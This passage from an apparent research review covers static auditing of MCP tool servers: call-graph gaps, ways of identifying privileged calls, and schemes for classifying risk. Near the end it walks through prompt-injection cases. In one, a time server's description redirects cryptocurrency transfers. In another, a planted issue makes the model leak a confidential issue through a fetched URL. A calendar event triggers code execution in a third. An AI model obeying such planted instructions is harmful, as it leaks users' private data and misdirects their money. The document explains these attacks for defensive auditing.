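A few missing connections in the call graph made many functions appear unreachable. The asciinema command line stores a class for each subcommand as a value, then creates an object from the one the user selects. Joern missed this step and everything below it in the call graph. Restoring four connections made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The same weakness could be severe in a tool server, because routers and handler tables sit at the top of its call graph.

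The errors also affected security results. Semgrep had flagged five possible vulnerabilities in asciinema functions that Joern's graph marked as unreachable, but all five functions ran. The researchers tried a rule that changed "unreachable" to "unknown" when a function's name or surroundings suggested an incomplete graph. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong results but none of the five security findings, because the break in the graph was often several calls higher up.

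Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose these two programs because Joern's graphs disagreed with graphs made by hand, so the error rates do not apply to Python programs in general. But broader measurements also show large gaps. The table combines the figures Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski gathered for the Python analyser PyCG with results from Bhuiyan and colleagues, from *CPyGraph* (2026), which analyses compiled Python, and from *ArkAnalyzer* (2025), which covers ArkTS, a stricter relative of TypeScript.

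| Code | Analyser | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Python projects | PyCG | Call graphs made by hand | About 70% recall |
| 39 Python projects | PyCG | Calls recorded during execution | 49% recall |
| Constructed Python tests | CPyGraph | Known answers | 98.9% precision, 100% recall |
| 50 JavaScript libraries | CodeQL | None | 60% of call sites unresolved |
| Real ArkTS apps | ArkAnalyzer | Call chains checked by hand | 99.7% precision, about 94% recall |

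CPyGraph's near-perfect result comes from test cases built to have known answers, so it is not a safe guide to performance on a real server. PyCG's lower figure is mostly due to calls on Python's built-in types, such as lists and strings, which matter little to a permission audit. The JARVIS paper, which presents another Python analyser, gives a more relevant comparison. It reports a recall of 76% for PyCG when every function is treated as an entry point, but 61% when chains of calls are followed from the application's real entry points. A permission audit also follows chains from real entry points, and one missing link is enough to lose a privileged call at the end.

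For JavaScript, Bhuiyan and colleagues also quote a recall of 62% and a false-edge rate of 70% for the analyser WALA. The false-edge rate is doubtful, because they later say WALA has few false positives. Their own result for CodeQL is more useful, because Zhang and colleagues use the same engine. However, the share of unresolved sites does not carry over directly, because Zhang and colleagues added their own pointer analysis and the result does not show how many of those sites led to anything privileged.

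This literature seems to lack figures for ordinary TypeScript. ArkTS is an imperfect substitute because its stricter rules make programs easier to analyse, but it offers some evidence that pointer analysis is worth the effort. *Context-Sensitive Pointer Analysis for ArkTS* (2026) reports 34.2% more call connections than a simpler type-based method. Using a language model to build the call graph is not an obvious improvement. In *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (2024), the conventional analyser Jelly outperformed the models on small JavaScript tests, though models have advanced a great deal since then.

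The reference call graphs also have errors. The hand-made graph of asciinema lacked 34 of the 145 direct calls that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski observed, although some of the 34 were property reads and `with` blocks that its makers may not have counted as calls. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) instead uses calls recorded during execution, because human annotators disagree with each other and so do static analysers. Recorded calls are certain to be real, but they cover only the code that ran.

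Call graphs can also contain false connections. When an object's type was unknown, Joern sometimes linked a method call to every method of the same name, which in a tool server could make a tool appear to have privileges it lacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reflection and dynamic calls may leave some targets unresolved, but they do not measure how many. The figures for CodeQL and PyCG suggest that missing calls are a larger problem than false connections. Like missed tools, missing calls would make Zhang and colleagues' count of privileged calls too low.

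Missing connections have a less predictable effect on taint analysis. Rafieian and colleagues point out that a lost call can hide a dangerous flow, or hide the check that makes a flow safe and so cause a false alarm. They built a system that adds warnings to Java analysers at the points where the analysis is left incomplete. On unseen programs, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps. A similar feature for Python and TypeScript would let an audit of a tool server show where its results are incomplete.

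### One representation for several languages

Zhang and colleagues analysed only Python and TypeScript because adapting the analysis to each further language takes a lot of work. This leaves out Go, which they found more often in official servers from cloud providers, and Java, which developers often choose for servers that must work closely with existing Java systems.

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one analyser, MCPPrivacyDetector, for servers written in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java and Go. The analyser searches for private data, such as passwords and access tokens, that a server writes to a log, sends over the network or returns to the model. CodeQL first parses each server's source code into a database that the analyser can query. The analyser then represents the code using elements that all five languages share: identifiers, attributes,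 calls, assignments and returned values.

For example, Python code might read an environment variable by calling `os.getenv("TRACKER_TOKEN")`, while JavaScript code would read the attribute `process.env.TRACKER_TOKEN`. The analyser can treat both as expressions that introduce a secret. It then follows the secret through assignments, function arguments and object attributes. These steps correspond closely to the first four rules of MCP-BiFlow.

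Even with the shared representation, each language needs some separate work, because somebody has to specify how a tool returns data in each framework and which functions write logs or send requests. The rule for secrets written directly into the code found cases in all five languages, but the rule that follows sensitive variables to the network or a tool's result found cases in only three. Yan and colleagues do not establish whether the other two languages had no such flows or the analyser missed them.

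Most of the findings did not require long paths through the call graph. Of the 1,317 servers with a reported leak, 1,110 triggered the rule for printing or logging a secret directly, while the two rules for flows to the network or a tool's result matched only 43 and 10. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the shared representation handles the long chains of helper functions that a permission audit has to follow.

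Its definition of a leak also differs from what a permission audit needs. One of Yan and colleagues' examples is a server that reads a key from the environment and puts it in the header of a web request. The invented `call_api` does this too, and sending a key this way is the normal way to log in to a service. For a permission audit, such a flow is useful because it connects a particular credential to the requests that use it, and so to the tools that can act with the user's authority.

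## How does it decide that a call is privileged?

The call graph gives the auditor a list of outside calls for each tool, and the auditor must then pick out the privileged ones. Researchers studying Android could use the operating system's own permission list for this, but no such list exists for the libraries that tool servers use. Auditors instead match calls against a fixed list of names, ask a language model about each call, or have a model read the whole project.

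### The Android permission maps

On Android, a call is privileged if it can make the operating system check the app's permissions, regardless of the auditor's judgment. But the documentation for Android 2.2 listed the required permissions for only 78 functions, so researchers had to work out the rest.

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, identified privileged functions by running them. They modified Android to log every permission check, then used test generators to call its functions with many different arguments. To confirm a result, they ran the test again with and without the permission. The tests covered 85% of the functions and found 1,259 that trigger a check. For six of the 78 functions with documented permissions, the documentation differed from Android's actual behaviour. Their analyser, Stowaway, uses the resulting map of functions to permissions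 to compare the permissions an app's calls need with those the app requests.

*PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) analyzes Android's source code instead. It finds the permission checks, builds a call graph of the system, and follows the graph backwards from each check to the functions that an app can call. For the same version of Android, it found 17,218 pairs of a function and a permission, only 467 of which involved documented functions. PScout includes a pair if any path through the code leads to the check, so some pairs may depend on paths that can never run. Au and colleagues had no verified map to test it against, so they compared its output with the permissions that 1,260 apps requested and with Stowaway's map. They concluded that at most 7% of the 292 pairs those apps used were wrong.

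Neither method works for tool servers, because the code contains no comparable checks to log or trace. Python's `os.remove` does not check for an MCP permission. The operating system checks only whether the user's account may delete the file, and a local server usually runs under an account that may. The issue tracker checks incoming requests under its own rules, in code that the auditor does not have. Android's map also covers only one system's library, whereas tool servers use thousands of packages from unrelated developers.

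Stowaway also missed some permissions that apps used through shell commands, and tool servers pose the same problem. Felt and colleagues checked its results by hand for 40 apps, in which it had reported 42 unnecessary permissions. Three of those permissions were necessary, two of them because the app ran a shell command that triggered a permission check. The map had no entry for what the command did. Similarly, an auditor can establish that `run_tests` starts a program through `subprocess.run`, but the effects depend on the program.

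### Where each study draws the line

There is no official list of privileged calls, so each study has to define privilege for itself. Zhang and colleagues count all calls to external systems, such as databases and cloud services, as well as local operations that could do damage, such as running commands and reading or writing files. This definition is broad enough to cover a search of public posts on Twitter, because the search calls an outside service. Li and colleagues look for operations on files, memory, the network and the system.

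Bühler and colleagues use a vocabulary of 18 capabilities, derived partly from Android. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each one to the closest Android permissions. After comparing the result with macOS's permission system, they removed permissions that only make sense on a phone and merged some of the others. They then added capabilities that desktop programs need, such as reading environment variables and managing processes. Android did not give them a way to find the calls that belong to each capability.

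The invented server calls `os.getenv` to fetch the token that gives it authority over the tracker. Bühler and colleagues have a capability for reading environment variables, which their program assigned to almost 80% of 296 popular servers. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the same call may not count as privileged, because it neither contacts an external system nor damages anything. Two audits that trace the same calls could therefore report different totals, depending on which definition they use.

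### Fixed lists

The simplest way to apply a definition of a privileged call is to list the calls that meet it. Li and colleagues keep such a list in a database, which they match against syntax trees. Besides file and process functions, its examples include `dns.resolver.query()`, which looks up internet addresses, and `malloc()`, a C function for allocating memory that few Python or TypeScript servers would call directly. Li and colleagues do not state how many names the database contains or how often a match is wrong.

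*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner with a separate rulebook. Each group of rules covers one kind of capability, such as running commands, and contains keywords, text patterns and a weight used to calculate a risk score. The scanner applies the rules to Python code and to the tools' descriptions.

A rule can take a call's arguments into account. For example, the pattern `open(..., 'w')` matches a call that opens a file for writing but not one that only reads. The `'w'` must appear in the call itself, so the pattern doesn't match `open(path, mode)` if the developer has set `mode` elsewhere.

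Fixed lists take little compute and give the same answer every time, and anyone can check a result by looking up the rule behind it. Their main weakness is missing libraries that their creators did not think of. For example, a list of standard Python functions would not include two of the calls that Zhang and colleagues found: `create_cluster_v2()`, which creates a cluster in an Amazon cloud account, and `place_market_order()`, which places a financial trade. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can match harmless code and miss indirect calls, and they suggest adding a language model.

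Research on web applications suggests how much a list can miss. *Artemis* (Ji, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analysed 250 PHP applications for flaws that let an attacker choose where a server sends its requests. Its analyser found 97 vulnerable paths when its list included only PHP's built-in functions, and 207 when the list also included functions from third-party libraries.

Most of the improvement came from popular libraries. The more widely used half of the added functions was enough to find about 85% of the 207 paths, so covering common packages can improve a list considerably. This may work less well for tool servers, because many of them connect a model to a single service that has its own library.

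### A language model for each call

Zhang and colleagues considered the range of libraries too wide for predefined rules. For every outside call in the call graph, their program asks a language model whether the call is privileged. The prompt contains:

- the call itself;
- the code around it;
- the list of modules that the file imports;
- worked examples that the researchers prepared by hand.

The imports help the model interpret ambiguous method names. A call such as `client.insert(row)` might add a row to a table in memory or a record to a company's database. If the file imports a PostgreSQL library, the call is much more likely to write to a database.

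A model may still lack information about a new or rare library, or may make something up. To reduce such errors, Zhang and colleagues gave the model search results, compared the answers of several models, and took votes over repeated runs. Voting helps with random mistakes but not with mistakes the models share. If they all misclassify a function called `sync()` as read-only because of its name, the vote will also be wrong.

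People then reviewed the results one by one, using official documentation and developer forums where the model seemed unreliable. Zhang and colleagues do not name the models or give an error rate for the automatic step, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers corrected. It is also unclear whether the reviewers checked the calls the model had rejected. If they checked only the calls it had selected, they would have removed wrongly included calls from the count without adding any that the model had missed.

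Because of the manual work, the study covers only 200 servers in depth. These contained more than 8,000 privileged calls. At the same average, all 1,609 servers would contain about 65,000.

Ji and colleagues did measure the accuracy of a similar step. They went through 7,406 functions from third-party PHP libraries by hand and found only 84 that take in user input or send web requests. They then gave three models each function's name and documentation, with one positive and one negative example:

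| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 87.3% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o selected 90 functions, of which 82 were correct, and missed two whose documentation gave too little information. The run cost $21. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. But identifying functions that send web requests is easier than the task Zhang and colleagues set, because whether a function sends one has a fairly definite answer. Whether a call is privileged depends on how the researchers define "privileged" and how well their examples convey that definition.

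Other work on finding vulnerabilities also supports using a model to extend an analyser's lists. *Less Is More* (2026) describes IRIS, in which GPT-4 only labels functions as sources or sinks and CodeQL does the rest of the analysis. On a set of Java programs, IRIS found 55 vulnerabilities, compared with 27 for CodeQL alone, and raised fewer false alarms. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) proposes AdaTaint, which has a model suggest sources and sinks from a project's code, commit history and documentation and then, as a safeguard, checks them against facts about the program.

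Ji and colleagues' approach also requires much less checking than Zhang and colleagues'. They classified each library function once and reused the answer, so they had only 90 selections to review for all 250 applications. An audit of tool servers could do the same for functions with one clear purpose, such as `create_cluster_v2()`. But the effect of a general function like `requests.request` depends on its arguments, so the model would still have to examine each call in context.

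### A model that reads the whole project

Bühler and colleagues do without a call graph. Their program, AgentManifestGen, lets a language model browse a server's code and documentation and asks which of the 18 capabilities the server needs. It works in two stages:

1. The smaller model gpt-5-mini explores the project and writes a draft manifest, with a short description of the server, a list of capabilities and a reason for each one. Because the output varies between runs, the program repeats this five times.
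2. The larger model gpt-5 receives the five drafts, along with access to the code, and merges them into a final manifest.

The program rejects any capability that is outside the vocabulary or lacks a reason. It skips installed dependencies and has the model list folders one level at a time, so a large project does not exceed the model's input limit. The merging stage often removed extra capabilities from the drafts of manifests that developers later accepted.

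Bühler and colleagues generated two manifests this way for each of the 296 servers, one with their own vocabulary and one with Android's, for $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest. Two of the researchers also wrote 48 manifests by hand for comparison, which took about 20 minutes each.

The Android version had the same difficulty with commands as Stowaway. It assigned phone permissions, such as reading text messages, to some servers because they control a connected phone through a command-line program. Bühler and colleagues counted these permissions as false positives because the servers themselves need the ability to run commands, not the phone permissions.

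A manifest describes the server as a whole. For the invented server, it would list the ability to run commands but not show that only `run_tests` uses it. That is enough for a sandbox, which restricts the entire process, but it doesn't help a user decide which tools to approve. The model also reads comments and documentation, which may be out of date or written by a malicious author to mislead it.

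### How accurate are the generated manifests?

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentManifestGen in two ways. They first opened GitHub issues for 96 of the servers, asking the maintainers whether the manifest was correct and complete. Seventy-one did not answer, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% accuracy in the paper's abstract is 17 out of the 21 maintainers who accepted or rejected the manifest. These 21 were not a random sample, because maintainers chose whether to reply, and Bühler and colleagues list this as a threat to their results. Even with a random sample of 21, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92%.

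They also report 100% recall from this test, because no maintainer named a missing capability. The comments they received were about manifests that allowed too much. One maintainer pointed out that the server worked only with web APIs and did not need to read local files. Another wanted the manifest to name the exact environment variables instead of allowing access to all of them.

The second test compared generated manifests with handwritten ones for 48 of the same 96 servers. Each comparison covered 17 capabilities, perhaps because the test counted writing and deleting files as one capability. The manifests agreed on 787 of the 816 yes-or-no answers, or about 96.5%. AgentManifestGen left out 23 capabilities that were in the handwritten manifests and added six that were not.

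That percentage looks better than it is, because most of the 816 answers are presumably "no". Across the 296 servers, four capabilities were common: network access (83%), reading environment variables (80%), reading files (74%) and writing files (49%). The rest were rare. If the 48 servers had similar needs, a program that marked every server as having the first three capabilities, without reading any code, would have matched roughly 90% of the answers.

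Bühler and colleagues also report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, which do not fit their own counts. If *T* is the number of capabilities that AgentManifestGen correctly included, then over all 48 servers:

- precision = *T* / (*T* + 6)
- recall = *T* / (*T* + 23)

Precision must be higher than recall here, whatever the value of *T*. The paper does not explain how the published figures were calculated; they may be averages over servers, or over both the "yes" and the "no" answers. The frequencies above allow a rough estimate. If the generated manifests contained three or four capabilities each, *T* would be between 138 and 186, precision about 96% or 97%, and recall between 86% and 89%.

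In the handwritten comparison, 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched exactly, compared with the 81% that developers accepted in the other test. The 23 omissions also cast doubt on the recall of 100%, since the maintainers of all 48 servers received an issue. Some maintainers of the affected servers may not have replied, and others may have overlooked the gap, because a missing item on a list is harder to notice than a wrong one. The handwritten manifests are not a perfect reference either, because only one person wrote each of them.

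Omissions matter more in an audit than in the sandbox for which Bühler and colleagues designed the manifests. If a manifest omits a capability that the server needs, the sandbox blocks the operation and the user sees the failure, but nothing in an audit report shows that a capability is missing.

### The calls of the invented server

Suppose an auditor has written this short list:

```
subprocess.run       starts a program
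os.remove            deletes a file
open(..., "w")       writes a file
requests.get         sends a web request
requests.post        sends a web request
```

The table shows the results each method could be expected to give for the invented server's outside calls. The fixed-list method searches all the code, while the model that judges individual calls receives only the calls that a tool can reach.

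| Call | Fixed list | Model judging each call | Model reading the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| `os.getenv` | Not listed | Depends on the definition and examples | Reads environment variables |
| `requests.request` | Missed | Privileged | Uses the network |
| `.json()` | Not listed | Not privileged | No capability |
| `subprocess.run` | Privileged | Privileged | Runs commands |
| `os.remove` | Privileged | Not asked, because no tool reaches it | Deletes files, unless the model notices that the function is unused |

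The list includes `requests.get` and `requests.post`, but its author forgot the more general `requests.request`. The server contacts the tracker only through that call, so both issue tools appear to have no privileges. The auditor can easily add the name once they notice the gap. They could find such gaps by having a model judge whether each unlisted call is privileged, then having a person check a random sample of those it rejects. The sample would also provide the error rate that Zhang and colleagues' study lacks.

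Adding the name would still not distinguish the two issue tools. Both reach the same line in `call_api`, where the variable `method` holds the request type. A rule that searches the call for `"PATCH"` finds nothing, and a model that receives only the code of `call_api` lacks this information too. The values `"GET"` and `"PATCH"` appear in its callers, `get_issue` and `close_issue`. The prompt would therefore have to include the whole path from the tool's entry point to the call, and the model would have to judge the call separately for each tool.

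## How are privileged calls classified by sensitivity and behaviour?

After listing the privileged calls, an auditor sorts them, because letting a model search the web is very different from letting it delete a database. Researchers have sorted calls by the resource they use, the type of access they need, and the effect they have. The table applies one scheme of each kind to the invented server, following Li and colleagues for the resource column, Bühler and colleagues for the access column, and Zhang and colleagues for the effect column.

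| Call | Resource | Type of access | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `os.getenv` | System | Read environment variables | Possibly not counted |
| `requests.request` from `get_issue` | Network | Outgoing network access | Remote reading |
| `requests.request` from `close_issue` | Network | Outgoing network access | Remote modification |
| `subprocess.run` | System | Execute commands | Command execution |
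| `os.remove` (unreachable) | File | Delete files | Command execution |

The effect column is the only one that distinguishes reading an issue from closing one, and the only one that puts deleting a file in the same group as running a program.

### Resources and types of access

Li and colleagues read servers' code by hand and chose four resource types. A server can appear in more than one row, and each share is out of all 2,562 servers.

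| Resource | Example calls | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | `socket.bind`, `connect()` | 1,438 | 56.1% |
| System | `os.system()`, `subprocess.call()` | 1,237 | 48.3% |
| File | `open()`, `read()`, `write()` | 613 | 23.9% |
| Memory | `malloc()`, `strcpy()`, `ctypes.CDLL()` | 25 | 1.0% |

Classifying calls by resource is easy because a function's name usually identifies the resource, but the resource is a poor guide to the possible harm. A server that only reads its own settings file gets the same type as one that overwrites the user's documents. The network type covers both a web search and a request that shuts down a cloud service. Li and colleagues describe the harm separately, in case studies. In one, a Twitter server could let someone silently alter the content of tweets. In another, an attacker could use a web-research server to insert biased content or steal the user's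 queries.

The memory type is an odd fit for tool servers. `malloc()` and `strcpy()` work on the program's own memory, and the main risk that Li and colleagues list for them is a buffer overflow, which is a vulnerability rather than a privilege. But `ctypes.CDLL()` loads a compiled library into a Python program, and the library's code then runs with all the server's rights. The possible harm from that call is much closer to that of running a command.

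The vocabulary of Bühler and colleagues is more detailed:

| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Filesystem | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set environment variables, execute commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to the clipboard |

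That makes 18 capabilities, but the comparison with handwritten manifests used 17. The individual scores confirm the figure of 17, since the worst manifest had four errors and scored 76.5%, which is 13 out of 17.

The vocabulary separates reading from writing for files, environment variables and the clipboard, but not for the network. Fetching a public web page and placing a financial trade both need only the capability for outgoing connections. This suits the sandbox that enforces the manifests, because its firewall allows or blocks addresses and does not examine what a request does. It is less useful for auditing a server that works entirely through a web service, since nearly everything the server can do falls under one capability.

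### Seven classes of effect

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 8,148 privileged calls in their 200 audited servers by what each call does and what harm could follow.

| Class | What it covers | Examples | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command execution | Running local code and commands, reading and writing local files | `subprocess.run()`, `os.remove()` | 902 | 11.07% |
| Cloud management | Managing services and resources in a cloud account | `create_cluster_v2()`, `session.get_credentials()` | 565 | 6.93% |
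| Remote modification | Creating or changing data in a remote service or database | `catalog.create_table()`, `postgres.insert()` | 882 | 10.82% |
| Application control | Operating private applications and handling personal affairs | `place_market_order()`, `move_media_func()` | 306 | 3.76% |
| Remote reading | Reading private data from a remote service or database | `database.fetch()`, `get_current_user_info()` | 1,948 | 23.91% |
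| Public internet retrieval | Searching for and fetching public data | `search_tweet()`, `service.cse().list()` | 3,272 | 40.16% |
| Other | Processing or creating content | `MarkItDown()`, `Translate()` | 273 | 3.35% |

Zhang and colleagues rate command execution, cloud management and remote modification as extremely dangerous because these calls can directly damage the user's computer, data or assets. These three classes contain 2,349 calls, or 28.8% of the total. The researchers consider application control high-risk, and say remote reading is unlikely to damage systems but can leak chat histories and personal information.

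The ranking is reasonable for whole classes but can be misleading for individual calls. It places `postgres.insert()`, which adds a row to a database, above `place_market_order()`. An unwanted row is often easy to remove, whereas a bad trade can lose money immediately.

The classes also overlap, and Zhang and colleagues give no rule for calls that fit two of them. Creating a cloud cluster, for example, changes something in a remote service, so it would fit remote modification as well as cloud management. A call's class also does not reliably show whether the call reads or changes something. `session.get_credentials()` only reads, yet it is in one of the three most dangerous classes, which makes sense in terms of harm because stolen credentials may let an attacker do anything the account allows.

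### Local files and public searches

Zhang and colleagues include all reading and writing of local files in the command-execution class and do not give separate counts, so the share of calls that actually run commands is below 11%. It could be much lower, since Bühler and colleagues found reading files far more common than executing commands.

Some file operations arguably belong with commands, because a tool that can write to any file can add a command to a script that runs when the user logs in. But a tool that can only read files, or only write to one fixed log, cannot do this. The grouping also makes the 28.8% figure harder to interpret, because it includes reading a harmless local file but excludes reading a private medical record from a remote database.

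Public internet retrieval raises the opposite problem. It is the largest class, although the calls in it expose no private data and change nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute its size to models' need for current facts, and they observe that servers built for other purposes often include a search tool too. They give two reasons for counting these calls as privileged:

- Some searches cost the user money, so an attacker could run up a bill.
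- The results may contain hostile instructions, which makes the tool an entry point for prompt injection.

The cost argument applies only to paid services. The argument about hostile text is stronger, but it concerns what enters the model rather than the authority the call uses. It also applies to many calls in other classes, since a private inbox or issue tracker can contain messages from strangers.

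Counting public retrieval changes the results substantially. Without it, 4,876 calls would remain, the share in the three most dangerous classes would rise from 29% to 48%, and the average per server would fall from about 41 calls to 24.

### One function, several classes

Many functions, such as `requests.request`, do not belong to a single class, so an auditor has to classify them separately for each tool that uses them.

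The type of web request, such as GET or PATCH, helps show whether a call reads or changes data, but it isn't reliable. In GraphQL, a query language that many web services use, clients commonly send POST requests for both, and the text of the query determines which one happens. Similarly, a database call such as `cursor.execute(sql)` reads data if `sql` contains a `SELECT` statement and deletes a table if it contains `DROP TABLE`.

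An auditor can classify a database call by reading its statement if the developer wrote that statement into the code. When the model supplies the statement, the tool can do anything the database account permits, so the auditor should use the most harmful class that applies. Taint analysis can distinguish the two cases.

A call's class can depend as much on the address it contacts as on the request it makes. If the invented server connects to a company's internal tracker, `get_issue` belongs under remote reading. If it connects to the public tracker of an open-source project, the same code counts as public internet retrieval. The server imports the address from its settings, so the tool's own code does not show which class is right.

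### Classifying whole tools

Users approve a request to use a tool, not each call inside it, so some researchers classify tools rather than calls. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, proposes three groups. Perception tools let a model observe its environment, reasoning tools help it plan or calculate, and action tools let it affect the environment directly.

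In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into these groups. A language model labelled the tools from the servers' documentation. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

| Group | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

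Developers publish more tools for reading than for acting, but users more often download servers for their action tools. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they count installations, not how often models call the tools.

The action group ranges from editing a document to sending cryptocurrency, so Stein adds two more labels. The first separates tools with a narrow purpose, such as using one web service, from general ones, such as a browser or a tool that runs any code. People agreed with the model less often on this label, in 72% of cases.

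The second label estimates the stakes from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Workers surveyed for O\*NET rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and each tool receives the score of the occupation it supports. This score measures the importance of a job rather than the harm one call could do. Stein gives grading students in bulk as an example of a low-stakes action, although wrong grades could matter a great deal to the students.

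NIST also proposes classifying tools by access as read-only, constrained write or broad write, and recording separately whether the environment is trusted. Constrained write is a helpful category that the seven effect classes lack. It fits `close_issue`, which can only change an issue's state to "closed". `run_tests` would count as broad write because it can run arbitrary code.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each tool as destructive or non-destructive based on its source code. A tool is destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This is a worst-case test, so a database tool that usually reads data is still destructive if the model can give it a `DROP TABLE` statement.

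Two language models from different companies applied the definition by reading the code of 366 tools. They agreed on 89% of the tools, and a third model settled the rest. In a separate check that covered every tool in 40 repositories, 319 of 1,519 tools, or 21%, were destructive. A rule-based program that looked for clues such as verbs, annotations and descriptions had flagged only 54 of the 319, partly because it failed to find some of the tools. This suggests that simple text rules are a poor substitute for reading the code.

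*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) covers many more servers, 67,057 in all. The categories it reports are hijackable servers, vulnerable code and suspicious tool descriptions. These do not indicate what a tool can do when it works as intended, although *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes the study as classifying tools by safety category.

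### Reversibility and target

Reversibility is central to the definition that Yao and colleagues use, but it is also where people and models disagreed. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers and were sure about 56. They disagreed with the models on five, and in all five the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless.

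The tool `close_issue` shows why it is difficult to classify a call as destructive or not. Anyone with the right access can reopen a closed issue, but many trackers email everyone who follows an issue when it closes, and nobody can take those emails back. Similarly, one storage service may move a deleted file to a bin while another erases it at once, and the server's code may look the same in both cases.

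Zhang and colleagues do not separate reversible changes from irreversible ones, so closing an issue and erasing a company's customer records both count as remote modification. Participants in the NIST workshop suggested reversibility as one basis for a risk-based scheme, along with how severe the possible harm is and whether its effects last. NIST cautions that such a scheme depends on the conditions in which people use the tool.

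One of those conditions is the call's target. The harm `os.remove` does, for example, depends on whether it deletes a temporary file or the only copy of a thesis. Bühler and colleagues require the user to approve specific targets when the server starts. The manifest may state only that a server reads files, but the user has to approve a particular folder before the server can do so. For network access, the user approves a particular address. A static audit has no user to approve the target, but it can record whether the developer fixed it in the code or left it to the settings or the model.

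Restricting the target does not always prevent harm. In one of Bühler and colleagues' tests, a malicious server that tells the time included an instruction in its tool description for the model to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to another recipient. The time server needed no dangerous privilege, because a different server with a legitimate transfer tool would send the money. The sandbox could not stop this, because the transfer tool still contacted a permitted service and only the recipient had changed.

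### Combinations of tools

An auditor cannot fully judge a tool's risk in isolation, because one tool can supply an instruction that another carries out. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) about the labels that servers can attach to their tools gives the example of `search_emails`, which "isn't safe or dangerous on its own". The post draws on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a model has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the model fetch the private data and send it out.

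An auditor can check each tool for these three abilities. The table shows the results for the invented server and for `fetch_html`, the web-page tool from fetch-mcp, assuming a company tracker that contains confidential issues and accepts reports from customers.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_issue` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `close_issue` | Possibly, in the tracker's reply | Possibly, in the tracker's reply | No |
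| `run_tests` | Yes, if the test code reads it | Possibly, in the test output | Yes, if the test code sends requests |
| `fetch_html` | No | Yes | Yes, through the web address |

The last entry is easy to overlook. `fetch_html` can send data as well as read it, because the model chooses the address and an address can contain data. Suppose an attacker posing as a customer files an issue with hidden instructions that tell the model to read confidential issue 12 and then open a page on the attacker's website, with the issue's text added to the end of the address. The model calls `get_issue` to read the text and `fetch_html` to open the page, and the attacker finds the text in the website's log. The check for private addresses in `fetch_html` does not prevent this, because the attacker's website has a public address.

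In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, this attack uses only remote reading and public internet retrieval, which are not among the three classes they rate most dangerous. The attack also shows that a request for a public page can carry private data out, which is a better reason for counting public retrieval than the cost of a search.

A tool that runs arbitrary code can provide all three abilities by itself. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers hid an instruction in a Google Calendar event. The model read the event through a calendar server and carried out the instruction with a code-execution tool. The invented server's `run_tests` could be used the same way if an attacker got a file into the tested folder.

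Zhang and colleagues point out that a server with many tools makes such attacks easier, because the attacker may find everything needed in one place. Otherwise, the attack depends on the user having connected the right combination of servers. An audit of a single server can list which of the three abilities its tools provide. But users often connect several servers at once, so a complete check has to cover every tool available in the session, including those built into the host.

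## How large is the permission footprint of real servers?

The size of a server's permission footprint depends on what is counted. An auditor can count call sites (places where the code calls a privileged function), distinct privileged functions that tools can reach, or pairs of a tool and a privileged function it can reach. If `os.getenv` counts as privileged, the invented server has four call sites, three reachable functions and five pairs.

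Changes to the code affect the three counts differently:

| Version of the server | Call sites | Distinct reachable functions | Tool–function pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The author copies the code of `call_api` into both issue tools | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| The author adds a tool, `reopen_issue`, that uses `call_api` | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| One tool that runs any shell command replaces everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

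The second version has 50% more call sites than the first, but its tools can do exactly the same things. The last version has the lowest counts but the most authority, since the model can do anything the user's account permits. The number of calls is therefore only a rough guide to what a server can do.

Other audits, such as the manifests of Bühler and colleagues, record only whether a server has each kind of privilege. Copied code does not affect these records, but they do not distinguish a server with one network call from a server with a thousand.

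### About 41 privileged calls per server

Zhang and colleagues found 549 projects in curated lists and 1,545 through a GitHub search, requiring more than 20 stars in both cases. After they removed duplicates and unrelated projects, such as tutorials, 1,609 servers remained. Almost half (788) give a model access to data, and 430 are tools for software developers. They drew 200 servers at random for the detailed audit to include both well-maintained company servers and less finished personal projects.

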